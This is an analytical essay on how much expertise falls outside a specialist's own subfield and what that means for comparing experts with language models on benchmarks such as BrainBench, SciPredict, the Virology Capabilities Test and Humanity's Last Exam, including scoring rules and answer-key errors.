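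A sample of only six people can also easily miss a weakness. If 40% of social and developmental psychologists lacked some general skill, a random sample of six would still include none of them about one time in twenty (0.6 to the sixth power is 0.047). Schunn and Anderson therefore marked differences on single skills that chance would produce up to one time in five, a much looser standard than the usual one in twenty. Their finding that the two groups had equal general skills is a little more credible as a result, because the looser standard makes differences easier to detect. The differences on single domain-specific skills are less credible, although the memory researchers' combined lead on those skills also meets the usual standard.

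The other psychologists probably looked better on this problem than they would have on an exam about the memory literature, which could well have separated the two groups of psychologists much more widely. Schunn and Anderson deliberately chose a problem that was free of jargon and easy for undergraduates to understand, and they explained both theories at the start. They acknowledge that experts probably need a good deal of specialist knowledge that the task did not test, such as familiarity with earlier theories and experiments.

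Schunn and Anderson note that cognitive and social psychologists go to different conferences, publish in different core journals and ask different questions, so that the comparison is almost one between separate fields. A psychologist who studies attention might have lost less than one who studies social behaviour. But all these psychologists analyse data in similar ways, and that shared training may be why their general skills carried over so well. We cannot tell from the study whether a historian's skills would carry over as well from one century to another.

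### Doctors diagnosing each other's cases

Medicine allows a stronger comparison because the same doctors can diagnose cases inside and outside their own specialty. Cardiologists treat the heart and pulmonologists treat the lungs, but both train first in general medicine. In *The robustness of medical expertise*, Rikers, Schmidt and colleagues (2002) gave doctors from both specialties two heart cases and two lung cases. The doctors studied each case, diagnosed it, recalled what they had read and explained the patient's signs and symptoms.

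Both groups were faster and more accurate in their own specialty. This result is more convincing than a simple comparison of two groups because two other explanations don't fit it. If the cardiologists had just been better doctors, they would have done better on all the cases, and if the heart cases had just been easier, both groups would have done better on those.

Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2002), in *On the constraints of encapsulated knowledge*, concluded that cardiologists and pulmonologists did not reason differently on cases outside their specialty. One theory holds that, with experience, doctors pack their detailed knowledge of physiology into a smaller number of clinical concepts, which let them go from symptoms to a diagnosis without working through the biology in between. The researchers had predicted that specialists would lose this shortcut outside their specialty and fall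 back on elaborate biomedical reasoning. But the doctors showed no significant difference between cases inside and outside their specialty in what they recalled or how they explained it.

In the follow-up study *Clinical case processing by medical experts and subexperts* (2003), cardiologists, pulmonologists and advanced medical students worked through two heart cases in four stages: history, physical examination, laboratory data and additional findings. The groups again differed mainly in speed and accuracy, although the researchers had expected the pulmonologists and students to focus on different parts of a case from the cardiologists.

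These experiments gave each doctor only two to four cases, too few to measure the loss of accuracy reliably or to rule out a subtle difference in reasoning. Their results still agree with Schraagen's, in that experts outside their subspecialty approached the problem in the usual way but more often reached a worse answer.

Specialists can also err outside their own area by favouring explanations from within it. Hashem, Chi and Friedman (2003), in *Medical errors as a result of specialization*, gave four cases each to 32 certified physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine. The physicians tended to "pull" cases towards their own specialty, thinking of more possible diagnoses within it than outside it and considering those diagnoses more probable.

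This habit may serve a specialist well in the clinic. Family doctors have usually sorted patients before a cardiologist sees them, so heart disease is likely. The same expectation becomes a bias when the patient could have any disease. A doctor who knows little about a neighbouring specialty may therefore give a wrong answer from a more familiar specialty instead of leaving a blank.

Doctors may not notice when this happens. Scott and Campbell (2018), in *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses*, cite research in which doctors' confidence in a diagnosis had little to do with its accuracy, and the mismatch seemed to be worse on harder cases. They also cite a 2002 study by Weingarten and colleagues as evidence that specialists working outside their area diagnose less efficiently and provide lower-quality care than generalists, even after adjusting for how ill the patients are. Scott and Campbell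 argue for broader training, so they had reason to stress such findings. The comparison with generalists also doesn't show that specialists do worse than outsiders, because treating patients with unclear or multiple problems is within a generalist's expertise.

### Larger studies that do not settle the size of the fall

Some newer studies offer more precise numbers, but none isolates the loss of knowledge outside a subspecialty. Calabrese, Pezzuto and colleagues (2021) report the largest gap, in *The Diagnostic Yield of the Multidisciplinary Discussion in Patients With COVID-19 Pneumonia*. They reviewed 27 patients who had died at their hospital in Padua in the spring of 2020, and used full autopsies to establish the correct diagnoses. Doctors from outside lung medicine, including emergency doctors, anaesthetists and infectious disease specialists, had made the original diagnoses, and 41%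 were correct. Working separately, experienced pulmonologists were right in 74% of cases, chest radiologists in 77% and pathologists in 93%.

This gap of more than 30 points between pulmonologists and doctors in neighbouring specialties is not a reliable measure of how far accuracy falls, because Calabrese and colleagues selected only patients whose death certificates gave severe COVID-19 pneumonia as the main diagnosis. The original doctors had therefore given all 27 patients essentially the same diagnosis. Their 11 correct answers match the 11 patients in whom the autopsy found COVID-19 pneumonia and no other disease. The study left out patients in whom such doctors had correctly recognised something else.

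The specialists also had the advantage of reviewing complete records after the emergency was over, and they could grade a case as definite, probable, possible or not COVID-19. The pathologists had a piece of lung tissue, which no bedside doctor had. Their 93% reflects that evidence at least as much as their knowledge. The study is reasonable support for consulting specialists, but it's poor evidence of how much less a neighbouring specialist knows.

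*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to measuring how far experts fall outside their specialty, although its purpose was different. The researchers asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked alone, and others saw advice from GPT-4, a 2023 model, in one of three formats. The researchers then matched cases to subspecialties to see how neuroradiologists, for example, did on cases from their own area.

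Step-by-step explanations from the model raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points overall and by 13 points among subspecialists on cases in their own area. If these radiologists had known their own areas far better than the rest of radiology, one might expect the advice to have helped them less there. The result only hints that they did not, because a standard textbook would have been enough for 80% of the cases, so most of the test covered knowledge that radiologists share. The model alone also outperformed every group of radiologists.

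Spitzer and colleagues compare formats of advice, but they do not compare the same subspecialists on matched and unmatched cases. However, every radiologist diagnosed all 20 cases and the data are public, so anyone could estimate a near-field score for radiologists without a new experiment. The estimate would be a useful start, though a rough one, because only 24 radiologists worked without advice from the model and each subspecialty had few matched cases.

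The smallest differences appear in a Swiss survey on acute cor pulmonale, a sudden failure of the right side of the heart that often follows a lung problem. *Knowledge Assessment on the Management of Acute Cor Pulmonale* (Bolt, Rudiger and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 71 generalists from internal and emergency medicine and 24 specialists in cardiology and intensive care judged whether statements about the condition were true or false. Another 15 experts, most of them involved in European work on acute heart failure, supplied the answer key.

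Across the 29 statements in the final analysis, the experts got about 90% right on average, the specialists 84% and the generalists 80%. The specialists and generalists did not differ significantly on any single statement. The gap between them is small given that 61% of the generalists were still in training and that the generalists rated their own competence well below the specialists'. The generalists did better than the specialists, by 62% to 50%, on the usefulness of clinical models for predicting outcomes in patients with a blocked lung artery.

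The test's design probably narrowed the gap. Guessing alone gives 50% on true-or-false statements, and Bolt and colleagues dropped 11 of the original 40 statements because the experts did not agree on them enough. Deep knowledge would probably matter most on such disputed points. The same rule meant that the experts scored at least 80% on every remaining statement, so their average is not a fair measure of how well they do in their own field.

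All these doctors also work in hospitals that treat the condition, so none of them was far outside their own field, and the statements came from published European guidance that any of them could read. Bolt and colleagues were surprised by the result, because their earlier survey on heart failure had found large differences between generalists and heart failure specialists. They suggest that the new survey differed because it included only hospital doctors. If so, the patients doctors see are a better guide to what they know than the official name of their specialty.

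### Which knowledge stays local

Experts' performance drops most outside their subspecialty when a question depends on having worked on that kind of problem before. Memory researchers knew which variables to test together, and sensory psychologists knew how to run a tasting. Someone from a neighbouring subspecialty could see that such a decision was needed but still not know what to decide. Experts also recognise diseases more slowly and less accurately outside their subspecialty, though the medical experiments are too small to show by how much.

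Methods that a whole discipline teaches carry over to other specialties much better than detailed working knowledge does. So does knowledge that neighbouring specialists use every week or that a widely read guideline has collected. Experts working just outside their specialty therefore tend to do badly when they need detailed working knowledge, but not when they design a study, judge evidence or organise a difficult problem.

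This distinction matters for comparisons with language models because most questions in tests such as GPQA have a definite answer that depends on detailed subject knowledge, the kind that seems to transfer poorly. On such a test, a chemist from a neighbouring subspecialty would probably lose much of a specialist's advantage. But this is an inference from a few dozen psychologists and doctors working on other tasks, which is too little evidence to put a percentage on the loss.

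The missing experiment would test PhDs from several subspecialties of one discipline on the same questions. If organic and physical chemists answered both their own questions and each other's, every question would be in-field for some people and near-field for others, so differences in difficulty would largely cancel out, as they did with the cardiologists and pulmonologists. Biologists or physicists with PhDs could answer the same questions to provide the out-of-field score. This test, unlike the virology test, would have to keep questions that outsiders can answer.

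Such an experiment would not need to be very large. Suppose 40 chemists each answered 30 in-field and 30 near-field questions and got about half right. Luck would typically move one person's score on 30 questions by about 9 percentage points, but it would move the difference between the two sets, averaged over all 40 chemists, by only about 2. A 10-point drop from in-field to near-field questions would be easy to see, even if real differences between people made the estimate somewhat less precise.

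It would help to score factual detail separately from questions about method, since a single total would hide the difference that the older studies found between them. Half the chemists could also use the web. If they recovered most of the loss in an hour of reading, the fall would matter much less in practice than if they did not know what to look for. Forecasts of experimental results would need a separate score, because specialists seem to have little advantage there to begin with.

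## Predicting results, where specialists have little advantage

A narrow specialty can explain why an expert does worse than a language model only if the expert does clearly better inside the specialty than outside it. Doctors were clearly better at diagnosing cases in their own specialty than in each other's, and memory researchers knew things about memory experiments that other psychologists did not. Predicting study results seems to be different, because researchers who work on a topic forecast its results little or no better than colleagues who don't. Their narrow specialty is therefore not the obvious reason when a model predicts results better than they do.

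Researchers predict results whenever they decide which experiment is worth running. Studies that compare people with language models at this rarely provide much evidence about subspecialties. The best evidence on subspecialties comes from forecasts by economists and political scientists, with no language model involved.

### Two hundred pairs of abstracts

The best-known comparison with models is BrainBench, which tests predictions in neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes how neuroscientists took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a second version of each with a different result. They might swap the roles of two brain regions, or replace "decreases" with "increases", but they left the background and methods unchanged and kept the text coherent. The person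 or model taking the test had to pick the real abstract. The main set had 200 pairs from the journal's five sections, which range from molecules and cells to behaviour.

The 171 people in the analysis had worked in neuroscience for ten years on average. The group included 43 faculty members and 43 postdoctoral researchers, but also 69 students who had not finished a doctorate. Each person judged nine pairs, six of them from the main set, and used sliders to rate their confidence and expertise on each one. Because nobody matched the pairs to people's subspecialties, many answers must have concerned research near a person's specialty rather than in it, and only the expertise ratings indicate which answers were in it.

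### How a model chooses

Luo and colleagues did not ask the models which abstract was real. They calculated how predictable each version was to the model and counted the more predictable one as its choice. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. Perplexity combines the probabilities of the fragments that actually came next into one number:

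Perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here t is the number of fragments, and p is the probability the model assigned to fragment xᵢ given all the fragments before it. The Σ adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole text. Lower perplexity means a less surprising text. If a model gave every fragment a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10, and if it gave every fragment one in two, the perplexity would be 2.

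Suppose two versions of a 100-fragment abstract differ in a single word. The model gives "increases" a probability of 0.4 and "decreases" 0.2, and all the other probabilities are the same. The version with "decreases" has a perplexity about 0.7% higher, and that small difference is enough to make the version with "increases" the model's choice. In a real abstract the later sentences matter too, because a changed result can make the rest of the text more or less likely.

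This method requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so Luo and colleagues used models that anyone can download, such as Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. Versions adapted for conversation did worse than the originals.

### What the scores show about specialists

With two options, guessing gives 50%, so the points above 50 are the more useful figure.

| Group | Correct | Points above chance |
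|---|---|---|
| All human experts | 63.4% | 13.4 |
| Fifth of human answers with the highest self-rated expertise | 66.2% | 16.2 |
| Average of 15 models | 81.4% | 31.4 |

The models beat guessing by more than twice as much as the experts did. Counting only the answers from people who considered themselves most expert on a pair raises the human score by 2.8 points, about a sixth of the 18-point gap. Every model beat the human average, and the models also led in each of the five sections.

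The 66.2% figure is imprecise. People gave only about five answers to each pair, so the top fifth contains roughly 200 answers, and the true accuracy of such answers could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 73%. The BrainBench results are therefore compatible with no specialist advantage or with one of about ten points. Even at 73%, the most expert people would be well behind the models.

Models and people also found different pairs difficult. Luo and colleagues ranked the pairs by difficulty for each model and for the human group. On average, the rankings of two models had a correlation of 0.75, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, while a model's ranking and the human ranking had a correlation of only 0.15. The human ranking is rough because it rests on five answers per pair, which lowers its correlation with the models' rankings. But it would take a lot of noise to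 reduce 0.75 to 0.15, so models probably choose their answers differently from neuroscientists, rather than in the same way with more reading.

### Memory and wording

The real abstracts may have been in the models' training data. To check, Luo and colleagues looked for text that a model predicts well but an ordinary compression program handles badly, a sign that the model has memorised it. They found this pattern in the Gettysburg Address but not in the BrainBench abstracts. This is limited reassurance, because the measure also barely separated scientific papers known to be in a model's training data from papers known to be outside it. In another check, the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early ones had more chance of leaking into the training data.

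In the most convincing check, Luo and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, an old and small design, from scratch on neuroscience papers published between 2002 and 2022. The smallest scored 63%, about the same as the human experts, and the largest scored 72%. Neither could have memorised a result from 2023. The largest beat the human average with no training on anything outside neuroscience journals, so a model does not need to cover every discipline to predict results better than people in one of them.

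Luo and colleagues also tested whether the models were detecting tampering in the wording, by giving them only the sentences that contained the altered results. Accuracy fell sharply, which means that the models had been relying on the background and methods as well. The wording may still contain some clues, but they can't account for most of the score.

### Later tests in other fields

Tests in other fields have given less one-sided results. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would answer in 70 survey experiments, then compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict the size of each effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were as accurate as those of human forecasters, or more so. GPT-4 could again have been recalling published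 results, but *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a later account of the project, notes that the model's training data ended before many of the studies appeared. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched 119 human experts in predicting the results of a single large experiment about emotions and gender.

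In AI research, a model's breadth alone was not enough to predict results in 2025. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which people and models predicted which of two research ideas would perform better. GPT-4.1, given extra training on 6,000 earlier pairs and a tool for finding relevant papers, scored 64.4% on ideas about language processing and beat 25 human experts by a large margin. OpenAI's o3, without the extra training, did no better than guessing on the full test, even with the same papers.

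Newer models need less help to predict results. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models to predict how proposed changes to a machine-learning program would affect its score. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes. The changes were practical adjustments to existing programs, which may be easier to judge than new research ideas, and no people took the test.

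*SciPredict* provides the best evidence on specialists in the natural sciences, and it found that they had no clear advantage over models without a specialty, even on questions from their own subdomains. The 405 questions concerned experiments published after March 2025, and some asked for a number or an explanation instead of a choice between options. Specialists got about 20% right, while the 15 models, which had no web access, scored between 14% and 26%. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now about a year old, so current models may well do better.

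The specialists were much better than the models at recognising which results were predictable. They rated how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they considered impossible to about 80% on those they considered very feasible. The models' own ratings were almost unrelated to their accuracy, but the models did better on questions the specialists had rated feasible. When choosing experiments, this ability could be more useful than a few extra correct answers. *SciPredict* did not test whether a scientist from a neighbouring subdomain could sort the questions equally well.

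### Forecasters inside and outside their own field

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 monetary and non-monetary treatments would affect people's effort on a task. An expert's field, academic rank, citations and experience with the setting of the experiment made no difference to accuracy, which surprised the forecasters. The average forecast, however, was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones.

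The experts as a group made numerical predictions that were closer to the actual results than those of students and members of an online sample, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. Non-experts often had a good idea of which treatments would work better but started from a wrong baseline, which shifted all their numbers in the same direction. The experts' advantage was therefore partly a sense of what typical results look like, which any researcher could pick up by reading a lot of similar studies.

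The result of one experiment with 15 treatments could be a special case. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field again made no difference.

The political scientist Philip Tetlock had reported much the same about world events. Over two decades, he collected predictions from hundreds of political experts on hundreds of issues, some outside the expert's own region or subject, according to Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005). He called people forecasting outside their specialty "dilettantes". *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's review of Tetlock's book in *The New Yorker*, says that specialists were not significantly more reliable than these dilettantes. A little knowledge helped, but Tetlock found that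 the returns to further knowledge diminished "disconcertingly quickly". Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, takes from the book that experts were bad forecasters, others were worse and simple algorithms were better.

If Tetlock's result applies to the specialists in the Soviet agriculture study, their forecasts would have been no more accurate than those of other political scientists, and their longer chains of argument were less valuable than they seemed.

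### Education economists and other economists

Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, compare how education economists, other economists and the public predicted the same survey results. They first asked 3,133 Germans whether public spending on schools should rise. One group got no information, another was told that the state spends €7,300 per pupil each year, and a third could click to see that figure. Economists and members of the public then predicted what share of each group would favour more spending. Nine of the economists had published in education economics.

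| | No information | Told the spending | Could look it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share in favour | 77% | 59% | 72% |
| Education economists' prediction (9 people) | 67% | 48% | 52% |
| Other economists' prediction (118 people) | 65% | 49% | 53% |
| Public's prediction (1,024 people) | 47% | 41% | 40% |

The average predictions of both groups of economists missed by about 14 points, and the public's missed by about 27. If the public stands in for experts from another discipline, the share of advantage lost is close to 0. Grewenig and colleagues attribute the economists' lead over the public to general forecasting skill. Economists more often reported reasoning their way to an answer, while most of the public relied on gut feeling. This fits the memory experiment, in which general skills carried over but detailed knowledge of memory research did not.

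But nine specialists are too few to establish this. The margin of error around their average prediction of 67% runs from about 57% to 78%, so education economists as a whole might be almost exactly right about the first group. The questions were also more about public opinion than about how schools work, though specialist knowledge could still have helped. In a similar survey in 2019, 78% had favoured more spending, and anyone who remembered and trusted that figure could have answered the first question almost perfectly. The specialists' average suggests that few of them relied on it.

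### Whether self-ratings hide a real advantage

BrainBench's weakest point is that it relies on people's own ratings to identify specialists. People use a rating slider differently, and a confident student may rate their expertise above that of a cautious professor. With about five answers per pair, the top fifth is usually the one person who rated themselves highest. On an obscure topic, perhaps none of the five was a real specialist, in which case 66.2% underestimates what specialists can do.

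One large study suggests that a better measure of expertise would have shown some advantage. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) had teams of social scientists predict monthly changes in 12 American trends, such as life satisfaction and political polarisation. Teams with a member who had published on a trend predicted it more accurately, but teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. UCLA Anderson Review quotes the project's leaders drawing the same contrast between a publication record and people's belief in their own expertise.

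But the benefit was tiny. Publishing on the topic accounted for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy, and in eight of the 12 trends the scientists did no better than a sample of the public. DellaVigna and Pope measured expertise by field, rank and citations as well as self-ratings, and found no benefit. The objection therefore weakens BrainBench's figure for specialists much more than it weakens the general finding. It is stronger in the natural sciences, where *SciPredict* matched people to questions properly but did not test specialists from neighbouring fields.

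### How much anyone could have predicted

Noise in the results does not explain why experts scored only 63% on BrainBench, unless the models relied heavily on traces of editing. Specialists would have little advantage if the results were mostly noise, because expertise cannot predict chance, and the outcome of a small or badly run experiment may be partly chance. But the models scored 81.4%, so the abstracts contained far more usable information than people extracted from them.

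*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that simple rules and models predicted behaviour as well as behavioural scientists did, and often better, partly because the scientists overestimated how well psychological interventions work. Specialists who share such a bias won't predict better than people outside their field, however much they know.

Noise better explains the low scores on *SciPredict*, where both specialists and models did worse on the questions that specialists considered hard to predict. If specialists had rated every question as either impossible or very feasible to predict, their overall score of 20% would mean that only about one in five was predictable. A test full of unpredictable results gives specialists little room to outscore anyone else, so their score is weaker evidence about the value of a specialty than the careful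 matching might suggest.

Effort may also matter. BrainBench participants answered an online survey without outside help, while *TasteVal* participants first spent hours reading about their topic. BrainBench participants would probably have scored higher with time to read, but the reading could have helped people in neighbouring fields as much as specialists.

Luo and colleagues suspect that results in neuroscience depend on many weak and noisy signals scattered across its subfields. If so, much of the evidence that bears on a question can lie outside its subspecialty, and narrow knowledge would limit the evidence experts can draw on even for questions in their own area. The Forecasting Collaborative found that interdisciplinary teams were more accurate, which fits this idea but could have other causes. Luo and colleagues suggest testing it more directly by adding papers from a related field,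 such as psychology, to a model's training data and seeing whether its predictions in neuroscience improve.

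## What a low score inside a specialty measures

When specialists forecast the results of experiments, some of their wrong answers can be due to chance. Chance explains less when virologists work out why an experiment failed, because other virologists have already agreed on the answer. Yet virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test got only 22.1% of the questions right, even though SecureBio had chosen the questions to fit their own methods.

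People who know their subject well can still get a low score. The questions may miss their specialties, the marking may be strict, or the test's makers may have removed all the easy questions. The answer key may contain mistakes, and the experts may have been short of time. Most of these problems lower the models' scores too, because models get the same questions and answer key. A problem can reverse the ranking only if it lowers the experts' scores much more than the models'.

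### Questions that miss the specialty

SecureBio relied on virologists to report which methods were among their top competencies. Someone who lists growing viruses in cell culture might get a question about a type of cell they have never handled. SecureBio would count that question as matched to their expertise, even though it is only near their field.

Suppose that a share m of the matched questions is truly in-field, and that experts score a on those questions and b on the others. Then:

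Score = m × a + (1 − m) × b

The virology test has no near-field score, so b has to be a guess. The table shows the in-field score, a, that would produce the virologists' 22.1% for each of two guesses at b.

| Share of questions truly in-field | In-field score if near-field is 15% | In-field score if near-field is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22% | 22% |
| 50% | 29% | 39% |
| 20% | 51% | 91% |

Loose matching can therefore make a respectable score look dismal. It could even have reversed the ranking in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. If the virologists' near-field score was 15%, their true in-field score would pass 44% only if more than about three quarters of their questions were outside their field. If their near-field score was 5%, the share would have to be a little over half. Both figures assume that o3 did no better on the truly in-field questions than on the rest. So many mismatches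 seem unlikely, since the virologists named the methods themselves, and the newest models score so high that only very poor matching could close the gap.

If this defence is right, the experts don't score low inside their specialty, but that specialty is even narrower. If only one in five questions about a virologist's best methods is really in-field, the virologist's score drops from 51% on those questions to 15% on the rest, which the same person had expected to handle. Someone with a failed experiment would still pick a virologist by the same sort of description and get the right answer about as often.

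SecureBio could check the matching with little effort by asking each virologist, question by question, whether they had worked on that kind of problem. People are unreliable at rating their own expertise, but they can more easily say what they have worked on.

### All-or-nothing marking

Each question in the virology test lists several statements, and test-takers get credit only if they select every correct one and none of the wrong ones. Epoch AI confirms that the virologists took the test in this format too.

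Strict marking of this kind can give a low score to someone who knows the subject well. Suppose a question has eight statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all eight right is 0.8⁸, or 17%. At 90% per statement, it is 43%. On the same assumptions, the virologists' score of 22.1% corresponds to judging about 83% of statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% to about 90%. The choice of eight is only illustrative; with five statements, the figures would be 74% and 85%.

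Many exams give partial credit. *The Relation Between Students' Theoretical Knowledge and Practical Skills in Endodontics* describes a dental exam in which students get a full point if they judge every statement correctly, half a point if they make one mistake and nothing if they make more. The table applies that rule to the same imaginary eight-statement questions.

| Marking rule | Virologists | o3 | Gap |
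|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 22% | 44% | 22 points |
| Half a point for one mistake | 40% | 63% | 22 points |
| Share of statements judged correctly | 83% | 90% | 7 points |

The choice of marking rule makes just as much difference with real students. *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* applied more than 30 published rules to the same students' answers. On 18 questions made up of true-or-false statements, the average mark per question ranged from 0.02 under the harshest rule to 0.96 under the most generous.

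The 83% figure probably overstates the virologists' accuracy, though, because mistakes tend to cluster. Someone who has never used a method will misjudge several statements about it, while someone who uses it every week may get them all right. In the extreme case, if virologists knew 22% of the questions perfectly and guessed at random on every statement in the rest, they would judge only about 61% of statements correctly. The same score of 22.1% could therefore reflect either quite solid knowledge or large gaps.

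Giving no credit for a partly correct answer can be fair. One wrong step can ruin an experiment, and a colleague who recommends three good remedies and one harmful one has not solved the problem. But if the correct statements are alternative remedies, someone who finds three of the four scores zero despite being very useful.

The all-or-nothing marking rule probably did not put the models ahead. If knowledge is spread evenly over the questions, whoever judges more statements correctly also gets more whole questions right. Uneven knowledge can change the order, but probably in the experts' favour, because specialists are more likely than models to have deep knowledge of some topics and not others. For example, a specialist who knows half the questions perfectly and guesses at the rest would judge 75% of statements correctly and get 50% of the questions right. A model that judges 85% of statements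 correctly on every question would get only 27% of the questions right.

Changing the test format has not put experts ahead either. Epoch AI notes that the virology test's format was harder for models than writing their own answers. SecureBio marks the written answers in World Class Bio against lists of points that an answer must and must not contain. On that test, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions, according to SecureBio's report of April 2026. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that some test designers suspect strong writing makes up for models' limited knowledge in written answers. But for models to outscore experts in both formats without knowing more, they would have to benefit from a different flaw in each.

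### Which questions stay in the test

Removing easy questions lowers everyone's score but usually leaves the order unchanged. The order is much more likely to change when test makers remove questions based on how models or experts did on them.

The choice of questions alone can determine whether an expert or a model scores higher on a test, even when they know equally much. Suppose each answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and 25 of their correct answers are to the same questions. If the test's makers drop every question the model got right, the expert scores 50% on the remaining questions and the model scores zero. If they instead drop every question the model got wrong, the expert still scores 50% but the model scores 100%.

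Such a filter would lower a newer model's score less than the scores of the models used to build it, because the newer model makes somewhat different mistakes. It would still have some effect, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models, as they were in the neuroscience test BrainBench. Filters based on experts' answers have the opposite effect, so GPQA's Diamond questions, for instance, would inflate the scores of the experts whose correct answers helped to select them.

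SecureBio's filter removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It was not based on models or experts. A model trained on the web should do well on the removed questions, so if the filter biased the comparison, it probably helped the virologists.

The choice of test made more difference than the filter did. In April 2025, o3 scored twice as high as the virologists on the virology test, but it got 78% on ProtocolQA, one point below the expert average. AI Frontiers reported that OpenAI's o4-mini got 34% on the harder BioLP-bench, four points below the experts. All three tests concern what goes wrong in biology laboratories, but anyone who had seen only the virology result would have overestimated the models' lead at that time.

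One reason may be that the mistakes in ProtocolQA are artificial. Its makers inserted errors into published protocols, and Epoch AI doubts that these resemble the errors people make in the lab. A careful biologist can spot an absurd temperature or a missing step without having met the problem before. The virology questions came from experiments that had gone wrong in particular laboratories. If this explains the difference, experts scored low on the virology test because it depended more on individual experience. Their low scores would then reflect a real limit on what one specialist knows, but would be weak evidence about their command of the general methods.

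### Mistakes in the answer key

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 very hard questions that experts in many disciplines wrote to test language models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the answers as unambiguous and easy to verify. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, tried its agent on the biology and chemistry questions and noticed errors.

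FutureHouse had experts review the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. The LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that FutureHouse found published research directly contradicting 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, later did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

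FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the exam. This is plausible for any test that rewards contributors for writing questions that models get wrong, because if a question's answer key is wrong, even a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several models attempted it eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team repaired another 1,143, some of which had a fault only in the explanation, and labelled the remaining 689 uncertain. The table shows how repairs to questions and answers changed four models' scores on the text-only part of the exam.

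| Model | Full exam, original | Full exam, corrected | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |

Bad questions had made the models' scores greatly understate their knowledge. From its original scores, DeepSeek-V3.2 seemed to know almost nothing about the questions in the last two columns, when it could answer nearly half of them. Bad questions could also lower a human expert's score. The corrections did not change the order of the models on the full exam, but on the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first, overtaking two models that had been about five points ahead.

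These gains may be a little too large, because models helped to find the faults. An auditor who looks hardest at questions where models disagree with the key will mostly find mistakes that lower models' scores. In a small example, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on existing statistics exams and rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys in a 28-question high-school exam, but this method would never reveal a wrong key that the models agreed with. A fair audit for comparing people with models would also recheck the questions that most experts failed.

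Nobody has published a similar outside audit of the virology test. Suppose 18% of the answers in its key were wrong, as in Scale AI's check, and neither the virologists nor o3 ever gave one of those wrong answers. Correcting the key would then raise the virologists from 22.1% to 27.0% and o3 from 43.8% to 53.4%, widening the gap by almost five points.

The virologists would catch up only if the answer key were wrong on many questions where the virologist was right and the model agreed with the mistake. Correcting each of these would take a point from the model and give one to the virologist, so about 11% of all the questions would need to be of this kind to erase o3's lead. Erasing the lead of Grok 4.6, the highest scorer at 67%, would take about 23%. Epoch AI considers an error rate of 50% implausible given how thoroughly experts reviewed the questions, but rates of 11% or 23% are possible.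 A reversal is still unlikely because nearly every error would have to favour the model. The cases that SecureBio noticed were ones in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and correcting those would raise the models' scores.

### When two specialists disagree

An answer key is clearly wrong when it contradicts an established fact. The virology questions are so technical that, in Epoch AI's words, they are "reaching the limits of expert consensus", which makes it harder to tell whether the test-taker or the key is wrong.

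One of the repaired questions in Humanity's Last Exam shows how this happens. It concerned a way to speed up a language model by having one model draft text and another accept or reject each piece. Test-takers had to say what share of the draft should be accepted if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 100%, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, because the question was about the method and not the hardware. An engineer who had watched the program run might well defend the original answer against a theorist who preferred the new one.

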